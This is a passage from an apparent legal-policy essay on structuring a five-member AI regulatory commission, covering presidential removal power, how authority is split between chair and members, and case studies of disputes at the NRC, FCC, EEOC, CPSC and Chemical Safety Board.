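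The wording of a supermajority rule matters a great deal. Suppose a commission has five seats, of which one party can hold at most three, and the president dismisses the two members from outside the president's party. If the statute requires approval from four-fifths of the members in office, the remaining three can do anything they all agree on. If it requires four votes, they can do nothing until the Senate confirms another member.

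The stricter version lets a president disable the regulator by dismissing two people. Voting thresholds can only block action, so they protect companies from a regulator that one party has taken over but don't help the public if the president wants no AI rules at all.

Members without protection from removal can still be useful when the White House isn't paying attention or doesn't want a public fight, and when members of the president's own party disagree with the chair. Much of a regulator's work is probably like this. A dispute over how to test a model for a particular weakness may never reach the president, and a rule that lets two members put it on the agenda would work much as it did when members were protected.

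### Whether presidents already had enough control

Sotomayor argues that presidents didn't need the power to dismiss members because they often choose the chair and influence commissions through the budget. The FTC's priorities shifted from one administration to the next even while its members were protected from dismissal. Gorsuch adds that a 2025 executive order extended White House review of major rules to many independent agencies. Phillips's work on strong chairs supports Sotomayor's argument, because a president who picks a powerful chair can usually stop commission actions the president dislikes.

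A president who controls a commission only through its chair can prevent action much more easily than produce it. At the FTC in early 2025, Trump's chair had the powers of the post from the first day. After Khan left, though, he could count on only two of the four votes. He could slow work that the Democrats wanted, but he needed one of their votes to adopt a contested rule.

The two Democrats were not a great obstacle to Trump. His nominee for the fifth seat was already before the Senate when he dismissed them, and confirmation would have given the Republicans a three-to-two majority. The dismissals gained him some time and left no opponents inside the commission to read its papers and write dissents.

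Other presidents could have had a worse problem, and Trump would have faced three opponents if Khan had stayed. On a commission of five with staggered seven-year terms, a seat falls vacant about every seventeen months if nobody leaves early. So Sotomayor is right that the chair gave presidents a lot of control, but that control depended partly on a custom that former chairs resign. Her argument also doesn't answer Roberts on his own terms, because he thinks the Constitution gives the president full control, regardless of how much a president needs in practice.

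### Whether a powerful chair needs separate confirmation

Rubinstein would give the Senate a bigger role. The Constitution requires the Senate to confirm principal officers, but Congress may let the president or a department head appoint inferior officers alone. Rubinstein argues that many chairs have enough power to count as principal officers in their role as chair, so confirming them as members isn't enough. He compares them to a deputy attorney general, who needs a new Senate vote to become attorney general, and to an associate justice of the Supreme Court, who needs one to become chief justice.

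Rubinstein applies two tests from earlier cases to decide whether chairs are principal officers. The test in Morrison v. Olson (1988) depends on who can remove an officer, how wide the officer's duties and jurisdiction are, and how long the job lasts. Most chairs would be principal officers on that test, because only the president can remove them and they run a whole agency indefinitely. The test in Edmond v. United States (1997) depends on whether Senate-confirmed officials supervise the officer's work. Rubinstein admits that this test has no clear result for chairs, because the other members supervise the chair to some extent but can't dismiss the chair, and the chair votes on how they do so.

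The constitutional argument has serious weaknesses. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that the head of the SEC was the whole commission, not its chair, and assumed that the president's designation of the chair was valid. Rubinstein replies that neither side had disputed the point, which is true but doesn't make the Court likely to change its mind. He also shows that chairs without separate confirmation, such as the FCC's, have as much statutory power as chairs with it, such as the FDIC's, but Congress's inconsistency doesn't prove that the Constitution requires one answer.

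If he were right, a commission could no longer elect a powerful chair or rotate the post, because a principal officer needs a presidential nomination as well as a Senate vote. This would go further than he intends, and it gives anyone who wants the members of a federal regulator to choose their own chair a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to keep the chair's powers modest.

Separate confirmation of the chair is more attractive as policy than it was when Rubinstein wrote, because Senate consent is among the few controls over a commission's leaders that remain after Slaughter. Rubinstein proposes that one vote could confirm someone as both member and chair, as happened with Jay Clayton at the SEC, although the law didn't require it. The president would then need a second Senate vote only to promote a sitting member.

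### What a drafter can still use

Staggered terms remain lawful. They spread the Senate's confirmation votes over several years and keep experienced members in place under any president who chooses not to dismiss them. But they no longer guarantee that a new president will have to work with members an earlier president chose.

Requirements about who may serve are more durable, because a president who dismissed a qualified member would have to nominate another qualified one. Gorsuch describes William Humphrey as a former congressman whose main qualification for the FTC seems to have been party loyalty, and who had close ties to a lumber industry that the commission had investigated. An AI statute could require that at least two members have experience testing models and that none have a financial interest in a developer. The requirements should leave a wide choice of candidates, since a narrow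 list would start to look like Congress making the appointment.

A duty to publish reasons for a dismissal is a weak safeguard, because a president could meet it with a single sentence, which is all Trump gave Slaughter. A statute could require more detail, or notice to Congress, which might embarrass a president who wanted to remove a member for protecting the public from a particular company. But if the statute delayed the dismissal until the president complied, the courts would probably treat the requirement as another limit on removal.

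Drafters should also plan for a court striking down the limits on removal. When the Supreme Court finds a removal clause invalid, it has usually struck out the clause and left the agency's powers intact. A regulator designed to be independent can then end up under the president's control with all its powers. The statute can prevent this, for example by providing that the power to license auditors lapses if the removal protection is struck down. It can also set an expiry date for the regulator's strongest powers. A later Congress that distrusted the arrangement could then let them lapse, without having to pass a repeal over a veto.

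A state has more freedom to protect members from removal, because Slaughter interprets Article II of the federal Constitution, which covers the president, not governors. The state's constitution and statutes determine whether the governor may dismiss members of a state AI commission at will. Protecting them from such dismissal might be worthwhile even though a state regulator has narrower jurisdiction and Congress can override it by law.

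In countries whose constitutions allow protected members, a drafter can still let the head of government choose the chair while the other members keep their seats. Cook's case suggests that the statute should then list the permitted causes for dismissal and also specify what notice members must receive, who hears their defence, and whether they can keep voting until someone has decided the case.

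## Sorting decisions into the chair's and the commission's

The statute has to divide the regulator's decisions between those the chair makes alone and those the members vote on. American statutes usually do this with a phrase such as "executive and administrative functions". People have disagreed about what that phrase covers since at least 1950, when Taft and Herzog read it in opposite ways.

### The wording of the 1950 plans

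Truman's plans for the FTC and the SEC are identical apart from the agencies' names. As printed in Statutes at Large, each lists the chair's powers over staffing, work assignments and spending after the word "including", so these three are only examples, and a chair can claim other functions of the same kind.

The limits on the chair are just as general. The chair must follow the commission's "general policies" and its regulatory decisions, findings and determinations. The members' control over appointments covers only the heads of "major administrative units", and their control over the budget covers only revising the estimates and dividing money among "major programs and purposes". The chair does not control the full-time staff in the other members' offices.

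The plans do not define "general", "major" or "administrative". Suppose an AI commission has a policy of testing the most capable models first, and the chair tests a weaker one first because it will be released sooner. The chair may have broken a general policy or may have distributed work. The plans support both readings and don't specify who decides which applies.

Later additions gave the chairs a little more power. The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 4 of 1961* (1961) let the FTC's chair choose which employees or members would perform functions that the commission had delegated. The U.S. Code's *Transfer of functions with respect to assignment of personnel to chairman* (2022) has the same rule for the SEC. Under such a rule, an AI commission could vote to delegate the licensing of auditors, but the chair would pick the person who decides each application. A drafter who wants a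 particular office to decide applications has to name it in the statute.

### The Chemical Safety Board's dispute

The Chemical Safety Board has five members and investigates chemical accidents. Its 1990 statute makes the chair "Chief Executive Officer" and gives the chair the board's "executive and administrative functions". By 1999 the chair, Paul Hill, was arguing that he had complete authority over everything except investigation reports, recommendations to certain other agencies, and regulations, which needed a vote. The other members replied that all substantive functions belonged to the board as a whole, which could also decide, within reason, what counted as substantive. After the board's general counsel failed to settle the argument, both sides asked the Justice Department and agreed to accept its answer.

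The Office of Legal Counsel's *Division of Powers and Responsibilities Between the Chairperson of the Chemical Safety* (2000) largely favoured the other members over the chair. The chair runs daily administration and carries out the board's policies, while the board makes policy and holds the regulatory authority. If the chair and the board disagree about who should decide something, the board's view prevails "as long as it is not arbitrary or unreasonable".

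Hill argued that Congress had repeatedly set these three matters apart in reorganisation plans for other commissions. The Office briefly reviewed the plans and found no such pattern. A Senate committee report on the 1990 statute did list the three, but as decisions the board could not delegate to a single member. The Office thought this weakened Hill's case, because the board could delegate its other responsibilities only if they belonged to it in the first place. His title didn't support his case either, because in company law a chief executive is subordinate to the board of directors. Where a statute doesn't settle how a body of several members governs itself, the Office usually starts from majority rule.

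The Office did limit the majority, which may not take away the chief executive's need for some room to manage. But even a mundane matter can become the board's business if it affects the board's duties. The Office declined to apply these principles to particular disputes because it didn't know the board's internal workings well enough. Its opinion is therefore a good guide to who settles a borderline case but offers little help with how to settle it. A later opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel added that the board as a whole also has some executive and administrative responsibility.

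The 2000 opinion also accepts that a chair can gain authority because nobody objects. Hill had pointed to the National Transportation Safety Board, whose chair had wide powers over its accident investigations. The Office replied that those powers came largely from the members' delegations and their acquiescence over the years, not from the statute. An AI commission could lose control of test protocols in the same way if its members let the chair approve the first few without comment. A statute can prevent this by requiring a recorded vote for every delegation.

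Under the Chemical Safety Board's *Board Order 28*, which cites the 2000 opinion, a majority vote settles any disagreement about what the order means.

### Budgets, staffing and contracts at the EEOC

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work, had a similar dispute in 1974. Three members objected that their chair, John Powell, was approving contracts without a vote. They asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), what they were entitled to decide. GAO's *Administrative Authority of The Chairman of The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1974) summarises the Comptroller General's main recommendation, that the commission vote on a formal policy about which contracts needed its approval. *Personnel* (Areeda and French, 1975), a file of White House papers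 on Powell, includes the full decision, which also covers several other powers.

The Comptroller General found that the chair prepares budget proposals but the commission must approve them and any significant changes. The EEOC's general counsel wanted to read "significant" narrowly, but the Comptroller General wanted it read broadly and assumed that most budget changes would raise policy questions.

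On staffing, he gave the chair authority over daily work assignments and the commission authority over the number of positions. He relied on a clause that let the chair appoint the employees that "it", meaning the commission, thought necessary. The current text in the U.S. Code's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* reads "as he deems necessary", which points to the chair. The choice of pronoun in an AI regulator's statute could therefore affect whether the chair or the commission controls the size of a testing team.

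The general counsel had also suggested that the chair could arguably reorganise the whole agency alone, although he thought doing so would be unwise. The Comptroller General disagreed, because an agency's structure affects how well it does its job and is therefore usually a question of policy.

Contracts were harder to sort. Everyone accepted that the chair could sign routine ones and that some contracts made policy. The general counsel said grants for training private lawyers in discrimination cases made policy, since choosing the recipients meant weighing the needs of different communities, but Powell disagreed. The Comptroller General refused to draw a general line between the two kinds. He had no real basis for questioning Powell's judgement about individual contracts because the commission had never adopted a policy on them. Once it adopted one, Powell would have to follow it unless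 it was "patently unreasonable or excessive".

The Justice Department reached nearly the same rule for borderline cases in 2000, but the EEOC decision shows more clearly that the chair's judgement stands if the members do nothing.

The ruling didn't end the conflict. In December 1974 Jay French, a White House lawyer, wrote a memorandum summarising the other members' and the general counsel's allegations against Powell. One was that Powell had told the staff to ignore a new organisational structure that the commission had voted for in November. French attached the Comptroller General's decision but doubted that Powell had acted unlawfully, because the statute put Powell in charge of administrative affairs.

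French was much firmer about an allegation that Powell had met an officer of a company the commission was suing and offered to take the case out of court. The statute gave the decision to sue to the commission and the conduct of lawsuits to the general counsel, so French concluded that Powell had no authority to make the offer. He could reach an answer from this specific wording, whereas the broad phrase had left him unsure even with a ruling on it, so a drafter should name as many decisions as possible and say who makes each one.

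### Who is the head of the agency

In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010), the Supreme Court had to decide who headed the SEC because Congress had let the SEC appoint the members of a board that oversees accounting firms. Congress may give that power to the head of a department. According to the syllabus, the official summary printed before the opinion, the SEC's head is "the several Commissioners, and not the Chairman". The SEC's powers generally belong to its members jointly, the other members do not report to the chair, and the chair's administrative work is subject to the full commission's policies.

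The answer depends on how Congress designed the SEC, so a court might decide differently about a statute that gave most of an agency's powers to its chair. This part of the 2010 ruling should still hold after Trump v. Slaughter, which concerned the removal of members, not the appointment of their subordinates.

The challengers warned that if the commission was the SEC's head, many of the chair's appointments would be invalid, including those of the people who run the agency's major units. The Supreme Court replied in a footnote that, even if those people were officers, the commission's approval was enough. An AI regulator's chief scientist who could license auditors or order tests might well be an officer. If the statute let the chair make that appointment alone, a developer that disliked a test result would have a reason to challenge the appointment in court.

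### Four questions to ask about each power

A drafter can turn these texts into four questions.

A decision that binds anyone outside the regulator should normally need a vote, because the 1950 plans leave regulatory decisions, findings and determinations with the commission.

One test is whether a decision sets policy, meaning that it will govern many later decisions or change how developers behave in general. The committee that advised the Hoover Commission in 1949 made a similar distinction. In a passage Phillips quotes, it wrote that the chair's responsibility for administration should not displace the full commission's authority over matters "of major significance to the agency". Contracts and staffing plans can be significant enough to count among these matters.

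Would the decision be hard to reverse? The 1950 plans don't include this test, but it matters because the other members often hear about a chair's decision only after it has taken effect. They can still change next month's staff assignments, but they can't take back a developer's secrets once the chair has sent them to a foreign government.

When a decision is needed within hours, the chair may have to act before the commission does. But urgency doesn't justify giving the chair final authority, because the commission can vote soon afterwards on whether the emergency order should continue.

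If the answer to any of the first three questions is yes, the commission should make the decision; otherwise the chair can. But applying this rule strictly would bring back the crowded agendas that the 1950 plans were supposed to end. Every demand for documents binds the company that receives it, so every demand would go to the commission, and five people can't debate them all.

The best way around this is to split the decision. The commission votes on a standing rule, the chair or the staff apply it to each case, and the members keep the power to take back a case. This works for decisions that come up often and resemble one another. A settlement with the industry's largest developer may have no precedent, so the commission should vote on it directly.

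### Fifteen decisions of a frontier AI regulator

The table applies the questions to a five-member AI commission. Its allocations are proposals. The 1950 plans and the two rulings support several by analogy, but no court or legislature appears to have settled them for this kind of regulator.

| Decision | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting capability thresholds | Commission | They determine which developers the rules bind |
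| Licensing auditors | Commission sets the criteria and votes on refusals and revocations; staff grant routine licences | A refusal can close a business, while a routine grant applies settled criteria |
| Demanding information from a developer | Commission authorises the investigation; staff send the individual demands | Each demand binds the company, but there are too many for separate votes |
| Approving test protocols | Commission; staff make technical repairs | The protocol can decide whether a model crosses a threshold |
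| Choosing which model to test first | Commission sets the criteria; chair applies them | The order can decide who reaches the market first |
| Publishing guidance | Commission for a new interpretation; chair for restating an old one | Developers tend to obey guidance even though it isn't binding |
| Ordering a developer to stop training or releasing a model | Commission; chair alone for a short period in an emergency | The order is binding and costly, but delay may be dangerous |
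| Imposing fines | Commission; staff for minor breaches | A fine binds the company and signals how the regulator will treat others |
| Settling a case | Commission | A settlement is hard to reopen, and other developers will treat it as a precedent |
| Filing a lawsuit | Commission votes to sue; general counsel runs the case | Suing commits the regulator to a legal position, but a case needs one person in charge |
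| Setting the budget | Chair drafts; commission approves the request, the main divisions and significant changes | Money determines which risks the regulator can examine |
| Hiring the chief scientist | Chair proposes; commission approves | The scientist runs a major unit and may legally be an officer |
| Making an agreement with a foreign testing institute | Commission approves the terms; chair manages the joint work | The regulator can't recall information it has shared |
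| Publishing a named model's test results | Commission, unless a standing rule already requires publication | Publication can damage a company or help an attacker, and nobody can undo it |
| Assigning staff and making routine purchases | Chair | These bind no developer, and the chair can change them next week |

The row on lawsuits follows the EEOC's arrangement, which is still in the U.S. Code. The EEOC's general counsel is responsible for conducting litigation, and the agency's attorneys appear in court at the commission's direction.

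The row on fines needs a precise definition of a minor breach. At the FCC, staff can handle cases worth up to $100,000 without involving the members. Phillips cites a congressional committee's finding that in 2005 a chair cut a recommended $1.3 million fine against T-Mobile to $100,000 to avoid a full review. A chair can get around a limit based on the final fine by reducing the fine. A drafter could instead base the limit on the largest fine the law allows for the breach, which the chair can't change.

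### Test protocols

A test protocol can change the effect of a threshold without changing the rule's text, even though it looks like a technical document that the chief scientist should write and the chair should sign.

Suppose the commission's rule requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. One model has a 20 per cent chance of completing each task on a single attempt. If the protocol allows one attempt per task, the model should complete about 20 per cent of them, and the rule would not apply. If the protocol allows ten attempts and counts a task as completed when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. A chair who controlled the number of attempts could therefore decide whether the rule covered the model, without a vote by the other four members.

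The same is true of other choices in the protocol, such as whether testers switch off the model's safeguards and which tools they let it use. The commission should vote on all of these and on the passing score.

The best objection to having members approve the testing protocol is that testing methods go out of date quickly, and members who meet once a month will hold the testers back. Some members may also understand the protocol less well than the people who wrote it. But the members don't need to approve every line. Staff could replace a leaked task or fix a faulty scoring program without a vote, provided they tell all the members and rerun the test on a few earlier models. If the repair moves any of those models across a threshold, it is a change of policy and needs a vote.

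### Testing order

Deciding which model to test first is close to what the 1950 plans call the distribution of business, so a chair would have a good claim to that decision. But the decision can have large effects. Suppose developers can't release a model until the regulator has tested it, each test takes six weeks, and there is only one testing team. If three developers submit models on the same day, the third test won't begin for twelve weeks.

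Airlines faced a similar queue at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly which routes. According to Phillips, Alfred Kahn moved two applications ahead of earlier ones after becoming the board's chair, which gave the applicants control of routes with little or no competition. At the EEOC, one complaint in the file Areeda and French compiled was that Powell had not consulted the members about which major cases to pursue, such as those against General Motors and Sears. French thought that choosing cases without consulting the members was probably also within a chair's administrative authority.

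Voting on each place in the queue would be slow and would encourage developers to lobby all five members. The commission could instead vote once or twice a year on criteria, such as putting the most capable models first and breaking ties in favour of the earlier submission. The chair would apply the criteria and could depart from them after sending every member a written reason. The chair would still have some influence over the order, because applying the criteria means judging which model is most capable before anyone has tested it.

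### Guidance

Companies tend to follow guidance even though it isn't binding, so its lack of legal force is a weak reason for a chair to issue it without a vote. Phillips cites research on no-action letters, in which staff tell a company that they won't recommend prosecuting it for a particular activity. Regulated companies consider these letters "a source of de facto law". If an AI regulator's staff wrote that a developer didn't need to report incidents its own employees had caused, other developers would probably stop reporting them too.

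The EEOC's members dealt with part of this problem in 1966 by agreeing that the first issue of any publication needed the commission's approval. The general counsel, who usually defended the chair's powers, accepted this in 1974 because publications often reflect the commission's policy. An AI commission could similarly vote when guidance first interprets a provision or changes an earlier interpretation, and let staff answer individual questions that the published guidance already covers. Staff will be the first to judge whether an answer is new, which can be difficult, so they should send their answers to every member, not only to the chair.

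### The budget

The legal texts are clearest about the budget. The 1950 plans reserve decisions on its main divisions to the commission, and the Comptroller General read the EEOC's statute in much the same way. He also cited a more precise 1969 plan for the Interstate Commerce Commission, which required the commission's approval before the chair submitted any regular, supplemental or deficiency request for money. The older wording, "revising budget estimates", leaves more room to argue that the chair can submit a supplemental request alone, and Powell was accused of submitting one without consulting his colleagues.

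It is still unclear what counts as a "major program." If an AI commission approved a single budget line for model testing, the chair could move all of it from biological risks to hacking without a vote. The statute or the commission's own rules should therefore divide the money by type of risk as well as by department. They should also require the commission's approval for transfers above a set share of any line, perhaps a tenth. Computing contracts should have a separate limit, because a long contract with one supplier can use up money that a future majority would have spent differently.

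### Powers that the statute does not name

No list will cover everything a new regulator does. Hill treated a list of three board powers as complete and claimed every other power. A chair of an AI regulator could do the same with the table above, so the statute should give any power it doesn't mention to the commission and let the commission delegate it.

The statute should also specify that a majority decides whether a disputed matter is administrative. A majority could abuse this power by calling every staff assignment a question of policy. The Justice Department's requirement that the majority act reasonably offers some protection, but it is unclear who would enforce it. Phillips finds few legal opinions on how commissions divide authority, and courts have mostly enforced only majority rule and quorums for final decisions. A clearer limit would bar members from directing individual employees,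 so that they could change the rules for testing but couldn't tell a particular tester what to do.

The staff also need to know whose instructions to follow while the chair and members disagree. At the EEOC, if the allegation was true, the chair ordered staff to disregard a commission vote. The statute can provide that staff must follow the chair's instruction until the members vote, and the recorded vote after that.

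## Putting someone in charge of staff, budget and information

A regulator's members learn about tests, cases and spending mostly from its staff, so the person who runs the staff also controls much of what the members know. A legislature can give that job to the chair, to a director whom all the members choose, or to a chief executive who works under a chair with no management duties.

### Three ways to run the staff

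The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors and nuclear waste sites, has the usual American arrangement, in which the chair directs the staff and controls how the agency carries out its budget. The NRC also has an executive director for operations, who takes direction from the chair. Who can hire and dismiss an official is therefore a better guide to who is in charge than the official's job title.

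California chose the second arrangement for its privacy regulator. Under the state's Civil Code, the California Privacy Protection Agency's five-member board appoints an executive director, who must follow the agency's policies. The board can let the chair or the director act for it between meetings, but it can't hand over the power to make rules or resolve enforcement cases. The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation has a similar arrangement, in which the manager is the chief executive but has only the powers the board confers, according to the statute Phillips quotes.

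Phillips says that a director whom the members appoint will report to all of them equally, "or at least" to those who voted for the appointment. On a commission of five, for example, three members could hire a director who withholds information from the other two. Requiring four votes would force the members to agree on someone more neutral, but it could leave the post empty for months.

The Office of Communications Act 2002 set up the third arrangement at Ofcom, the United Kingdom's communications regulator. A government minister appoints the chair, who leads the board, while a chief executive runs the staff and sits on the board. Large companies often divide the work this way. Phillips notes that the chair develops the agenda and makes sure directors are informed, while the chief executive manages the business. An American strong chair does both jobs, so nobody else at the top is responsible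 for checking that the members know enough to vote.

Separating the jobs of chair and chief executive doesn't remove the imbalance in information, since a chief executive with a seat on the board still knows far more than the part-time members. But it gives the chair a reason to ask what the chief executive has left out. For an AI regulator, whose most important facts will be in technical test reports, that is an advantage over the American practice of combining the two jobs.

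### Approving the heads of major units

Where the chair runs the staff, the most common safeguard is a members' vote on the chair's choices to head major units. Phillips cites such provisions for the NRC, the FTC, the SEC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

The power to approve unit heads gives members less control than it seems to, because they vote once and the head then works for the chair. At the SEC, Phillips reports, the chair generally chooses the director of enforcement despite the approval rule, and the director reports only to the chair. A chair may also be able to avoid the vote by naming an acting head or reassigning existing employees.

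A drafter can close most of these gaps by listing the posts the rule covers and applying it to acting heads after, say, 60 days. The members should also vote before the chair dismisses or transfers anyone in a listed post. At an AI regulator, the list should include the chief scientist, the general counsel, the head of enforcement and the secretary. The secretary matters because that person keeps the record of votes, and a dispute at the CPSC in 2021 depended on what was in the official record.

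### Yucca Mountain and the budget memorandum

The NRC's members could vote on senior appointments when their chair, Gregory Jaczko, stopped the agency's review of Yucca Mountain, the site in Nevada where the government had planned to bury nuclear waste. The Department of Energy had applied for a licence in 2008, then tried to withdraw its application after the Obama administration decided to end the project. In June 2010 a licensing board inside the NRC refused to allow the withdrawal.

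A few months later a new financial year began without a budget, and Congress funded the government with a temporary measure. Jaczko used a routine memorandum on spending during this period to tell staff to start closing the review, as the proposed budget would have required. They had to stop work on a volume they believed was nearly finished, which covered the site's long-term safety.

The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, spent seven months investigating allegations that Jaczko had closed the review improperly and without his colleagues, that he was holding up the commission's ruling on the licensing board's decision, and that he controlled information so tightly that the other members couldn't do their jobs. Nuclear News' *OIG issues report on investigation into closeout of Yucca Mountain Project* (2011) quotes Bell's findings at length.

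On the first allegation, Bell found that Jaczko had the authority to issue the memorandum. The NRC's general counsel supported him, and the instruction was consistent with the administration's decision and with government guidance to spend prudently under a temporary budget. But Jaczko "was not forthcoming" with the other members about his intention to stop the safety work. He expected that they might see it as a policy decision for the whole commission, so he gave three of them differing amounts of information beforehand and told the fourth, Kristine Svinicki, nothing. Two of the three didn't fully understand what the memorandum would do. Jaczko nevertheless told the executive director that all the members knew about and supported it.

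After the memorandum went out, a majority of the members disagreed with stopping the work. One of them, William Ostendorff, proposed that the commission tell staff to continue. Jaczko then told two others, William Magwood and George Apostolakis, that he would not have issued the memorandum without their commitment to support him. Both chose not to vote, and Ostendorff's proposal failed for lack of a majority.

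Bell attributed the delayed ruling partly to weak procedures. The members had voted in writing, but by custom the commission didn't make a decision final until everyone agreed on the wording of the order. Nobody consistently enforced the deadlines either. At a hearing printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The NRC Inspector General Report on the NRC Chairman's Unilateral Decision* (2011), Representative John Shimkus, a Republican, said that every member had voted or abstained by the end of October 2010, but that there was still no decision in June 2011.

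Bell described Jaczko as the "gatekeeper" who decided which matters were policy and which were administration. The other members therefore couldn't be sure they were told about every matter they were entitled to decide. Bell added that any member could still bring a policy matter to the commission by writing a memorandum and winning majority support.

Jaczko (2011) replied in *Statement of NRC Chairman Gregory B. Jaczko* that Bell's conclusions "reaffirm that my actions have been and remain consistent with established law", but he did not respond to the findings about what he had told his colleagues. At the hearing, Shimkus accused him of "outright malfeasance". The Democrats Gene Green and Henry Waxman stressed that Bell had found no breach of the law, though Waxman thought the complaint about withheld information was legitimate.

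Both parties could find support in the report because Bell cleared Jaczko's use of the budget but criticised how he dealt with his colleagues. The finding that cleared him should worry a drafter more. If a chair can lawfully end a major safety review by deciding how to spend money before a new budget passes, the commission has less control over policy than its statute suggests.

Secrecy was only part of the problem. By the time Ostendorff made his proposal, Magwood and Apostolakis knew what the memorandum did and could have voted to reverse it. But they were under pressure to keep commitments they had made when at least some of the members hadn't understood the plan. The rules also favoured the chair, because the work stayed stopped unless three members acted. An AI statute could reverse this by requiring a vote before the chair stops any project that the commission has approved. A chair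 who wanted to cancel a half-finished study of whether a model can help design a pathogen would then need three votes, and the study would continue until the chair had them.

### The FCC under Kevin Martin

In 2008, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce investigated a more general complaint about a chair's control of staff at the FCC. The agency's Republican chair, Kevin Martin, was alleged to have manipulated or suppressed reports and data. The committee's Democratic majority staff reviewed several hundred thousand documents and interviewed 73 people, according to ARRL's *Congressional Committee Members Release Report Lambasting FCC Chairman Kevin Martin* (2008). ARRL, the national association of amateur radio operators, had sued the FCC over one of the matters in the report, so it was not a neutral observer.

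The investigators found that Martin had made the other members' work harder by not giving them "direct and unfettered access" to the staff and their expert advice. They also found that he had manipulated or withheld information in some cases. One concerned the sale of cable channels individually instead of in packages, according to a summary of the report by Nancy Pelosi's office, also titled *Deception and Distrust* (2008). The report also covered the reduced T-Mobile fine.

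When Martin became chair, nearly every senior post at the agency changed hands, and some experienced employees ended up in junior jobs. The investigators acknowledged that new chairs often reorganise, but they thought the scale of this reorganisation was highly unusual and had probably delayed important work.

Martin said in an interview that the investigators had found no violation of law or procedure, and that he had followed the same process chairs of both parties had used for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel faults leadership at FCC*. An FCC spokesman argued much the same in TV Technology's *House investigation finds FCC abused power*. Martin had also written to the committee's chairman that bipartisan majorities had adopted 95 per cent of the commission's items, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *FCC Chairman Martin Under Fire*.

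The complaint about information could be valid despite that figure, because members can vote for an item without knowing what the chair left out of the file. The figure also covers only the items that Martin let them vote on.

The report has weaknesses too. The committee held no hearing because witnesses feared for their jobs, so nobody cross-examined the anonymous employees the report relied on. The investigators did not substantiate all twelve allegations they examined. Joe Barton, the committee's senior Republican, did not endorse the findings, according to Next TV's *Democratic Report Slams FCC's Martin*.

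A court ruling independently supports one of the investigators' findings. The FCC had adopted rules for sending internet signals over power lines without releasing some of the engineering studies it relied on. Martin correctly pointed out that this began under his predecessor, but the investigators found that the FCC kept withholding the studies while he was chair. In April 2008 a federal appeals court ruled in ARRL's case that the FCC had broken the law by withholding them.

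Martin may well be right that he followed normal practice, but if so, the law let chairs of both parties limit their colleagues' access to staff. A right to question employees also does little good if they expect the chair to move them to a worse job for answering. An AI statute should therefore protect testers and engineers who give information to any member, and make an unexplained transfer soon afterwards a reason for the inspector general to investigate.

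### The CPSC's disputed operating plan

In 2021 two Republican members of the CPSC, Dana Baiocco and Peter Feldman, outvoted the Democratic acting chair, Robert Adler, to change the priorities in the agency's operating plan. The plan sets each office's projects and resources for the year. The two held a majority for a few weeks because one member had left and the Senate had not yet confirmed a new chair. A lawyer on the staff declared their vote void.

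On 24 September they passed the plan by two votes to one, after adding more than 50 amendments without advance notice. The changes included 27 more port inspectors, work on a mandatory rule for nursing pillows, and a ban on TikTok on the agency's devices. Adler called this "Government by Ambush", according to the National Law Review's *CPSC May Have Fiscal Year 2022 Operating Plan Not Without Controversy*. At his request, the acting general counsel reviewed the vote and decided that it was "null and void" because the members had not followed the agency's decision-making procedures.

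Adler (2021) wrote in *Further Statement of Acting Chairman Robert Adler on Fiscal Year 2022 Operating* that those procedures "go to the heart of transparency, due process, and reasoned decision-making". He complained that his colleagues had tried to change the agency's spending and safety priorities without seeking legal or technical advice. Senator Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the committee that oversees the CPSC, called the nullification "a brazen act of sabotage" and alleged that Adler had instructed the lawyer to do it, though the official record mentions only a request for review. Wicker's letter appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Raises Concerns Over CPSC Acting Chairman’s Nullification of FY2022 Operating Plan*.

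On 1 October a majority resolved that the general counsel had no authority to nullify a vote and that the plan had passed. The CPSC's published *Fiscal Year 2022 Operating Plan* (2021) gives 24 September as its approval date.

The agency's Inspector General, Christopher Dentel, later criticised both sides, finding "procedural irregularities" in the vote and concluding that the nullification was improper, according to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC IG Urges 7 Steps to Avoid Repeating 2021 Vote Conflict* (2022). The agency's new general counsel, Austin Schlick, replied that the procedures were sound but people had applied them inconsistently. The CPSC Office of Inspector General (2022) printed his reply with its *Report of Investigation into Irregularities in the FY 2022 Operating Plan Vote*.

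Adler's complaint was fair, because a member who sees 50 amendments for the first time at the vote can't judge them, and neither can a chair. But if a lawyer who works under the chair can cancel a vote, the chair can defeat a majority by asking for a legal opinion. Less than three months later, the FDIC's general counsel blocked a Democratic majority under a Republican chair, so neither party has a lasting interest in giving staff lawyers this power. A statute can require three days' notice of amendments, let a majority waive the notice by a recorded vote, and leave disputes about procedure to the members, who should all receive the lawyer's advice.

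The secretary could have helped prevent the dispute. Dentel recommended considering a stronger role for the CPSC's secretary in applying the procedures. Schlick replied that the agency had rewritten the job description and that the secretary now reported directly to the general counsel. This may improve communication, but it also puts the secretary, who keeps the record, under the office that had wrongly voided a vote. At an AI regulator, a majority of the members should appoint the secretary, and the chair alone should not be able to dismiss the secretary.

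The CPSC and NRC disputes also concern different stages of the budget. The CPSC's members vote on the request to Congress and again on the operating plan. A CPSC record from 2021 shows that one member proposed changes to the request, failed to win a majority, and then supported the original draft. At the NRC, Jaczko acted at a later stage, when the agency was spending money under a temporary measure. Members who vote on the request and the plan can still lose control if the chair decides what happens when money is late or falls short. The operating plan should therefore list which projects the staff will cut first.

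### The right to see what the chair sees

Some statutes give members an explicit right to information. The most detailed official interpretation of such a right concerns the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members advise the Secretary of Energy on safety at nuclear weapons sites. The board's chair is the chief executive and supervises employees, "subject to such policies as the Board may establish". Each member has equal responsibility for decisions, one vote, and "full access to all information" about the board's functions, powers and mission.

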